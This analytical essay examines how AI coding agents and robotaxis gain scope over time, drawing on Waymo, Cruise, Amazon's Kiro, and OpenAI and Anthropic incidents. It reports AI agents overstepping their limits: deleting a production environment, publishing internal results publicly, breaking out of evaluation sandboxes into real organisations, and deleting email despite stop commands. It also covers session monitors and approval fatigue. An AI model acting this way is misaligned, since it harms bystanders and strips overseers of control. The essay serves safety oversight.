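Interruptions have increased, but many have little to do with preventing harm. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 of them by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In some others, the user wanted to do the next step personally. The trends in interruptions and automatic approval also come from separate averages, so they don't show how often people interrupt sessions in which they approve everything automatically. An interruption can also come too late to stop a command that finishes in a second.

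Some of the rise in automatic approval among experienced users may reflect who kept using the product, since people who trusted the agent from the start were probably more likely to reach 750 sessions. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have been adjusting the settings to match preferences they already had.

### The limits people describe

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, 58.9% to email or other personal information, and 56.1% to root privileges, which give full control of a computer. Only 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files, though 69.2% were less likely to allow this than other requests.

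These limits are much stricter than bypass mode or a rule that allows every Python command, either of which can let an agent read sensitive files and delete others without asking. The limit on root access may be harder to get around, because the usual command for obtaining it often requires a password.

The two sets of figures don't prove that people break their own rules. The survey's respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they used several products. Even if they were typical of Claude Code users, the 38.3% who did not rule out access to sensitive data could account for all the sessions that start in bypass mode.

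A person could easily save a setting that violates their own limits on what an agent may do. People describe those limits in terms of consequences, such as exposing customer data, while an allow rule is a pattern that matches commands. A user can save a rule that allows Python commands without deciding anything about customer data, even though a Python program can read any data the user's account can.

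The interviews contain examples of limits weakening in practice. One participant sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions, and another described reading nothing when work was due in three hours. A third gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. But some participants who gave blanket approval still kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code out of reach.

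Asking people to write down their limits in advance may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could set standing rules for an agent but set most of them to "ask". When the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original request.

### Twenty changes, each slightly worse

Reviewing every change does not prevent scope creep if the reviewer always uses the latest version as the baseline. Suppose a team accepts any change that raises the rate of some harm by no more than 5%. If the original rate is *r*₀, the highest rate this rule permits after *n* changes is

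*r*ₙ = *r*₀ × 1.05^*n*.

After 20 changes, the rate could be 1.05^20 ≈ 2.65 times the original, although no reviewer ever accepted an increase of more than 5%. Twenty additions of 5% of the original rate would only double it. The rest of the increase comes from compounding, because each increase applies to a rate that has already gone up.

The factor of 2.65 is an upper limit rather than a forecast. If ten changes each raised the rate by 5% and ten lowered it by 5%, the agent would end up slightly safer. Ordinary software updates might balance out this way, but expansions are more likely to keep raising the rate, since extra access rarely makes an agent less able to do damage.

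Any one of these increases would be hard to detect in a staged rollout. If the original rate is one harm in 10,000 sessions, detecting a 5% rise takes about 64 million sessions per group, according to the sample-size formula for canaries. Comparing the latest version with the original to detect the whole rise, from 1 to 2.65 in 10,000, takes only about 105,000 per group, roughly 600 times fewer. But the team can make this comparison only if it can still run the original configuration on similar work, or has a good record of how that configuration performed.

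A tighter limit on each change would keep the total increase down but make testing even harder. To hold the total to 5% over 20 changes, the team could allow an increase of only about 0.24% per change.

Medical researchers face the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Researchers use these trials when withholding an effective treatment would be unethical, and they may accept a small loss of effectiveness for benefits such as fewer side effects. Suppose a drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the margin is five percentage points. A second drug that cures 65% might pass against the first, and a third that cures 60% might pass against the second. Two trials later, a drug that cures 50%, no better than the placebo, could pass. Statisticians call this drift "biocreep". To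 limit it, trial designers can compare new drugs with an established treatment whose benefit over placebo is well documented, rather than with the latest drug to pass.

Such a steep decline is unlikely in well-run trials. With the usual statistical threshold, a drug that is worse by the full margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Drugs that are worse by less than the margin pass more often, so slower drift remains possible. A software team that checks only for a statistically significant difference has much less protection, because a small test will usually show no such difference even if the change made the agent worse.

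A human baseline can drift too. Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, and cited broad allow rules as a sign that manual review had already become habitual. If users become less careful, a future default could match the average user and still be less safe than today's. To prevent this, a team would have to keep the standard fixed, for example by testing each new default on the same set of dangerous commands and requiring the same score.

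### More use under the same settings

An agent can also become riskier even if nobody changes its settings, because people give it different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session, based on freelance marketplace prices for similar work, rose by 27%.

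A mistake during deployment can affect customers immediately, while a mistake in a draft may never leave the developer's computer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sessions spent operating software cause serious harm ten times as often as other sessions. If the rate for other sessions is *r*, the overall rate would rise from

0.86*r* + 0.14 × 10*r* = 2.26*r*

to

0.79*r* + 0.21 × 10*r* = 2.89*r*,

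an increase of 28% with the same permissions. If the number of sessions also doubled, the expected number of harmful sessions would be about 2.6 times as high. Growth on that scale is realistic, since Anthropic says that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

An allow rule that someone saved while fixing code in October could still apply when they began deploying software in April. More valuable work isn't necessarily more dangerous, though, and Anthropic's study doesn't measure harm.

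Each request can also set off many actions, about ten on average in Anthropic's sample and sometimes more than 100. The 99.9th percentile length of an uninterrupted turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so an administrator who watched only typical use would have missed this growth. Turn length did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

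People seem to supervise agents less when the work is harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, among agents that outside developers built through its interface. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Most of the actions were harmless, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample. If that share stayed constant, doubling the use of agents would double the number of irreversible actions.

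### Growth inside one robotaxi permit

Robotaxi permits can accumulate in a similar way. Each of California's approvals for Waymo added to the territory where the company may operate, and Waymo serves only a small part of the total. The unserved territory resembles an agent's unused permissions, except that Waymo says it validates its system before driverless operation in any new area. An agent can use an old permission as soon as a task requires it.

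Waymo also has some protection against a series of slightly worse releases, because its reviewers compare each one with human drivers as well as with earlier releases. But the comparison with human drivers would be slow to show a decline, because Waymo's injury crash rate is so far below the human rate that 35 successive releases could each be 5% worse than the last before Waymo's rate passed it. Reviewers would have to catch the problem long before then by comparing new releases with earlier ones, and they are more likely to catch it if they keep an old release as a fixed reference.

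More cars, longer hours and additional neighbourhoods all add miles, and more miles mean more crashes at a given crash rate. At Waymo's published rate, the roughly 50 million miles that the fleet drove in the second quarter of 2026 would produce about 34 injury crashes, and twice the mileage about 67. The effect on a city's road safety depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. Human drivers would average about 190 injury crashes over 50 million miles, so robotaxi trips that replace human driving should reduce injuries. Trips that people would otherwise have made by train, or not at all, add some injuries.

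Waymo reviews part of this cumulative risk itself through the mileage cap in each approval, but it does not publish the caps or say how often it has raised them. Waymo can enlarge its fleet without the DMV's advance approval, though the quarterly reports the DMV now requires should help it notice when a problem that was tolerable in a smaller fleet has grown with the fleet.

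## Failures after an expansion, and how scope was cut back

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eleven weeks later, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

### Cruise in 2023

Until regulators approved an expansion in August, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only late at night and in part of San Francisco. The case for expansion was based on the company's driving record in the city and its passenger safety plan. City officials objected because robotaxis had blocked traffic and fire engines. Eight days after the approval, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars and a fire engine collided.

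On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The crash happened on a city street, in conditions where Cruise had long been driving, so the wider permit had not exposed the car to an unfamiliar kind of road. The problem was the car's fallback of pulling over after a collision. This is usually sensible, but not when a person is under the car, and Cruise's validation had evidently not dealt with that possibility well enough.

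The DMV said Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and set no date for reinstating them. Two days later Cruise halted driverless operation across the country, and it then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It never regained the permits. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

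### School buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release rather than a move into a new city. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed for the resulting recall, describes the software change.

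Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new release, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

School buses on city streets were well within the approved domain, so validation should have covered them. Waymo does not say which tests the release passed. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the fault, which appeared only afterwards. Road testing in July would also have included few school buses.

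Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation the same month in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Austin school district eventually counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

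The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but could not require it to. NHTSA wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had complied. Waymo relied on a software fix, which it installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Installing a fix in stages reduces the damage if the fix is faulty, but leaves some cars with the old fault for longer. On 14 November, three days before the update reached every car, police issued the last of the 12 citations that Waymo links to this fault.

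Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. By then every car had the new software, so the recall took no cars off the road. It mainly created a public record and made Waymo answerable to NHTSA for the remedy.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is also investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses, according to Engadget.

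Another NHTSA investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo reported that collision to NHTSA the same day. When a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone, there is no crash report, so somebody has to notice the violation and report it.

### Stalled cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, where residents and city officials could see them. The company paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

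Waymo explained within days that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a queue formed and some cars waited in the road.

Validation had covered a dark traffic light, but apparently not a whole district of dark lights with hundreds of robotaxis driving through it. A test with one car could pass every time, because one car never has to queue for help. Years of fleet growth had made the failure possible, but no recent permit had caused it. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It did not need a regulator's approval to return to service.

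The software change addressed power cuts, but large events can also overwhelm a fleet. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists traffic disruption during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's later problems.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo acted much faster on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept driving. The sensors worked, but the software responded wrongly. The approved domain included rain, but Waymo had evidently not prepared its cars well enough for the flooding that heavy rain can cause on fast roads.

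The same day, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of its driving system to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, without waiting for new software. It decided on a recall four days later, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the form in May. The restriction was not enough, and Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas that month.

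Waymo took longer to fix its failures on freeways. It had begun offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after millions of test miles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what followed. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved its handling of known closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

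The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update helped the cars recognise construction zones and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

This remedy also failed. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV imposed its ban on 11 November. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, so the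 company kept its service on other streets.

Construction is common on freeways, and the domain description Waymo filed with the state does not exclude it. Waymo's validation therefore needed to cover closed lanes, but the company has not published how many closures its cars met in testing or how they handled them. Five of the six April failures happened on one day, and all seven May failures on another. Cars with the same software will tend to repeat a mistake at the same closure, so hundreds of good trips past other closures may provide little warning.

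Waymo decided for itself when to return to freeways after the April and May restrictions, and both times its cars entered construction zones again. To return a third time in California, Waymo needs the agreement of the DMV, which wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Because the ban covers driverless testing as well as service, Waymo can gather new evidence on the state's freeways only with specialists at the wheel.

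Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the first, which concerned closed freeway lanes. The second concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. The two recalls brought the year's total to at least four. The school-bus recall was already the company's fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

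### Kiro and the AWS outage

In December 2025, the AI coding agent Kiro deleted a working environment at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the agent chose to "delete and recreate" the environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon had set an 80% target for its engineers' use of the tool weeks earlier.

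The Financial Times revealed the outage in February 2026, citing Amazon employees. It reported that Amazon treated the agent, Kiro, as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. Amazon has not published any test of how Kiro would behave with that level of access.

Amazon attributes this to user error. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro normally asks before acting, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also says the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, and only in one region. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to production systems.

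Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, and a person or an ordinary script with the same access could also have deleted the environment. But a script deletes only what someone has written it to delete, while an agent can choose deletion as a way to finish a task that nobody expected to involve it. Huang similarly argues that the engineers had authorised help with coding, but nobody had authorised the decision to delete the environment. Access that is tolerable for a script can therefore be too broad for an agent, so "user error" is only part of the explanation.

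### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI deliberately widened an agent's operating envelope when it gave some of its staff a long-running model, which it later had to pause. OpenAI's existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits its users had set. In one case it published results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company.

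Validation had not covered the relevant condition, persistence over a long run. Each action could look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole was not, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI also found that the model got worse at remembering instructions as a run grew longer, and trained it to retain them.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. This is good evidence about the failures OpenAI knew of but weaker evidence about others, because the tests and the replay both came from incidents that staff had noticed. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

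OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The next day it disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation differed from internal use in both setting and kind of task. By August, OpenAI was assessing workloads individually before letting them resume and had reduced standing privileges (access that accounts hold all the time), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Many workloads were still waiting for more secure environments.

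### Anthropic's evaluations

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a model tries to break into a simulated company's computers so that researchers can measure its skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six test runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

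Nobody had decided to let the models do this. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. Neither company knew that the models' scope was wider than intended, so neither had evidence to support it. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, which is safe only if the environment is sealed.

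The earliest incident dated from April. A competitor's announcement prompted Anthropic to start a review on 23 July. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. In a letter, the Office of Congressman Casar points out that the first incident went undetected for about three months, and argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

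Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the end of August, it had resumed its evaluations with extra controls, including a classifier designed to raise an alarm in real time.

The company's explanation changed over the same month. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. By the end of August, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and that it had since added a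 deliberately misconfigured test. The later explanation is more convincing. An open connection made the harm possible, but the models' behaviour also mattered, since one of the three carried on after recognising that its target was real and another stopped.

### Wrong decisions and accidental scope

Waymo decided to open freeways to its robotaxis, and OpenAI decided to let staff use its new model, both on evidence that turned out to be insufficient. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend because the company started with a few monitored users and could stop quickly. In Anthropic's case, an open connection widened the models' scope without anyone deciding to widen it.

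In a second incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for its own evaluation. The model took unauthorised actions there too. The institute could have asked beforehand whether it had enough evidence to grant that access, but Anthropic and Irregular had no reason to ask in the first incident because they believed the model had no internet access.

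Better evidence and stricter review can prevent a wrong decision, but they don't help with access that never comes up for review. To catch that kind of error, someone has to check the actual envelope. For example, before an evaluation, a simple program could try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and cancel the run if it succeeded. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

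If the engineer in the Kiro incident had broader permissions than anyone intended, as Amazon says, the access was a configuration error. But treating an agent as an extension of its user was a policy, and pressing engineers to use it more was a management decision. Correcting only that engineer's permissions would leave the policy and the pressure in place.

Waymo's school-bus failure came from an update that made one behaviour worse. The company released the update deliberately and did not change the operating envelope, so a rule that required new evidence only for new places or permissions would not have covered it.

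### Why these cases give no failure rate

These cases are included because something went wrong and became public. Expansions that cause no trouble generally go unreported, so the cases don't show what share of expansions fail. Robotaxi companies also have to report crashes and safety defects, while the public learned of the Kiro outage from a newspaper and the two AI laboratories chose what to publish. Because of this difference in disclosure, more robotaxi recalls than agent incidents would not show that robotaxis are more dangerous.

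Counts within one company can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

NHTSA's remark that most school-bus violations came after the fix has a similar weakness, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period after the fix lasted nearly a year. Suppose the fault caused 20 violations in the first two months and the fix removed 80% of them. The remaining two a month would add up to 24 in a year, more than before the fix, even though it had worked fairly well. School holidays would lower that number and a larger fleet would raise it. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period. Waymo's lack of citations since March should also be compared with the number of encounters,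 since schools close for much of the summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a witness or a camera records it.

The six runs are about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. This is not the rate at which a model with an open connection attacks a real organisation, because the review covered runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many of those had the same open connection and an unreachable target. Four of the six runs also came from one evaluation and reached the same organisation, so they are closer to one event than to four.

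### Five ways to withdraw scope

| Means | Who can use it | How fast | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The manufacturer, or NHTSA by order | Waymo decided 4 days after the flood and 71 days after the first known school-bus case | The cars, which usually stay in service |
| Permit suspension or restriction | A state regulator | 22 days after the Cruise crash, 6 after the Burlingame incident | Service in other states |
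| Fleet pause or restriction | The operator | The same day for flooding, the next day for freeways in May | The operator's freedom to resume |
| Revoked credential | Whoever controls the account | Seconds, once someone decides | Other credentials, and data the agent has already read |
| Changed default | The vendor | From the next new session or update | Settings that users have saved for themselves |

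The quickest way to take robotaxis off a road is for the operator to pause service itself, and it can limit the pause to one type of road in one kind of weather. The weakness is that the operator also decides when to resume, whereas a regulator can keep a restriction in force even when the operator wants to resume.

A recall is poorly suited to an emergency. In the school-bus case, Waymo had already replaced the affected software when it filed the recall. The same was true of its May 2025 recall of 1,212 vehicles, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) limits to software that predates a November 2024 release.

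In the agent cases, no public authority had a power like the DMV's. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to pause and what to require before resuming. A customer can revoke an agent's credential without the vendor's help, which is far more dependable than telling the agent to stop. Huang describes a Meta researcher who gave an agent access to her email and told it not to act without her approval. The agent's memory system lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. It kept deleting them despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, and she had to end the program by hand.

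Changing a default is the weakest of the five for an urgent problem, because it doesn't reach people who have chosen their own settings. It can also come late. Anthropic, for example, took 34 days to restore Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

In most of these cases, the delay came before anyone used the switch. Anthropic stopped its evaluations about three months after the first incident but within a day of starting to look, so stopping them instantly would have left the total delay almost unchanged. Waymo decided to install a fix 38 days after the first known school-bus case and took another 18 days to finish installing it. In both cases, faster detection would have helped more than a faster switch.

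The people at risk could rarely use any of these means themselves. Austin's schools could ask Waymo to keep away at certain hours, and the construction workers on Route 101 could only get out of the way. The organisations that Anthropic's models reached could have fixed their own weak points, but they couldn't stop an evaluation they didn't know was running.

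## Normalization of deviance as an explanation

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in April 2026 and again in May, and the company sent them back to freeways in June. People often explain decisions like this as normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually starts to treat a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Writers on AI have since applied it to agents, often in a looser sense that is harder to test.

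### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through. The night before, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had objected to launching in the cold. A presidential commission blamed managers who had apparently broken NASA's rules under pressure to keep to the schedule. Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake but involved no misconduct.

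For years, NASA found damaged O-rings after shuttle flights. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a five-step sequence that repeated from one launch to the next. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring; NASA officially acknowledged it; engineers analysed the evidence; NASA officially accepted the risk; and the shuttle flew. The first acceptance set a numerical standard for tolerable damage, and the shuttle's safe return made that decision a precedent for flying with similar damage.

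Each review therefore started from what the previous one had accepted. The limit moved a long way in under a decade, although nobody decided to abandon it. A software team that compares each new version of its agent only with the previous version can drift in the same way.

Vaughan had expected to find broken rules and spent about a year looking for them. In 1985, for example, managers put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after a flight with extensive damage, and the project manager then waived it before every flight until *Challenger*. The commission took the waivers to mean he had ignored the constraint. Vaughan found that a launch constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception that the review allowed. The words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts also alarmed the commission, but charts for other shuttle parts used them too, because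 NASA's procedures required engineers to judge whether each residual risk was acceptable.

The engineers who opposed the final launch had helped write the earlier assessments. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the damage did not alarm them more. After some flights came back with damage, the next ones had little or none, which suggested that a repair had worked. Other damage had such unusual causes that it seemed unlikely to happen again. Later, damage became so common that it looked like a normal part of how the boosters worked.

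Money and deadlines discouraged NASA from stopping to investigate a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The agency's structure also hid how serious the problem was. Engineers began a launch review with thick packages of charts and arguments that could last all day, but by the time the review reached the top level, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Senior officials knew about the damage but saw little of the uncertainty behind the decision to accept it.

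### A safety factor that did not exist

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was more interested in the reasoning. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials treated successful flights as evidence that erosion was safe. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment suggested that a ring would fail only when cut to a depth of its full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

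Feynman compared the O-ring erosion to a cracked beam in a bridge. An engineer may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to leave a margin for the unforeseen. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody fully understood why some eroded more than others, so erosion of a third of the radius on one flight did not mean that the erosion on the next would be no worse.

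NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as about 1 in 8. The damaged rings were further evidence that the true rate was not tiny, but officials had treated them as a reason for confidence.

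Feynman found the same pattern in the main engines, where the changes to the standard are easier to trace. Under the original rule, engineers could approve an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failure. Cracks then appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A twofold margin would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Some officials also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had failed. The federal aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure. Feynman accepted that the officials' argument might be correct, since inspections could catch cracks that grew slowly, but he doubted that anyone knew enough about how fast they grew.

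Feynman compared flying again with damaged seals to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan objects that NASA's staff were not gambling, because engineering analysis had convinced them that the shuttle was safe to fly. Both can be right, since Feynman shows that the inference was bad and Vaughan explains why it persuaded competent people who followed the procedures. If she is right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have stopped the launch.

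### From the shuttle to AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes and endorses it. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as dependable even though models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has supplied some of the text. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and customers loosen or drop human review. He writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

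Willison had been worrying about the same thing. He asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before an attack causes large, well-publicised losses.

The warning is sound, but it differs from Vaughan's account. Willison summarises her idea as organisations "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards", whereas her main finding was that people at NASA had followed the protocols. A manager who reads his version might look only for careless staff and miss a careful review that uses the wrong baseline.

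NASA also had physical evidence of a problem. Many of the teams that Rehberger describes have seen no attack, so they have no anomaly to accept. Their mistake is to infer too much from that. A closer parallel to NASA would be a team that sees its agent obey a hidden instruction, finds that no data left the company, and therefore lets the agent keep its access.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to the companies that build AI models. They look for four conditions there: pressure to release products, reassurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. They find signs of all four, including safety policies that companies write, apply and enforce themselves, and competition between laboratories.

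One of their historical cases particularly resembles the gradual expansion of an agent's permissions. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down in rare situations. During development, the company gave MCAS more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings later triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

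Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and do not test whether AI companies have normalized deviance. They acknowledge that much of their evidence could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, from aviation to healthcare. This finding makes it plausible that normalization also occurs in AI, but it is not evidence about any particular AI company.

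### Other reasons why people become less careful

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general explanation in 1997. He described work as bounded by three limits, beyond which the organisation runs out of money, the staff have more work than they can bear, or an accident happens. Managers push work away from the first limit and staff push it away from the second, so it tends to move towards the third, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. The engineer who stops reading an agent's permission requests because work is due in three hours fits this description well. The Kiro outage might also fit, given Amazon's target for use of the tool, although no public evidence connects the target to the permissions of the engineer involved.

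Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) adds a longer history. As Barkett and colleagues summarise it, organisations under constant competitive pressure move towards the edge of safe operation in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify. Vaughan also gives pressure an important role, so all three accounts can be true of one accident. Her account differs by including the official analysis that turns a warning into a standard.

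Approval fatigue does not require an organisation. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people caught fewer of the commands after dozens of prompts in a single session. None of them had analysed a warning or accepted a risk, and they may just have been tired.

People sometimes check less because they have learned what a system does well. This may be why experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically yet interrupt more often. Such learning is sensible for common mistakes, which give users plenty of feedback, but after 750 sessions a user may still have learned nothing about rare ones such as password theft. A user can therefore have good reason to stop checking test runs but still need to check network requests.

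Failures can also increase without anyone becoming less careful. Koopman argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that each tenfold growth in a fleet turns a new set of quirks into problems.

| Explanation | What changes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | An accepted warning becomes the next standard | Later approvals cite the earlier acceptance |
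| Cost and workload pressure | People save money or effort | Shortcuts increase near deadlines or after budget cuts, with or without earlier warnings |
| Approval fatigue | Attention declines | Reviewers miss more as prompts accumulate and recover after a break |
| Justified learning | People know more about the system | Checks decline only where results are good, and return when results worsen |
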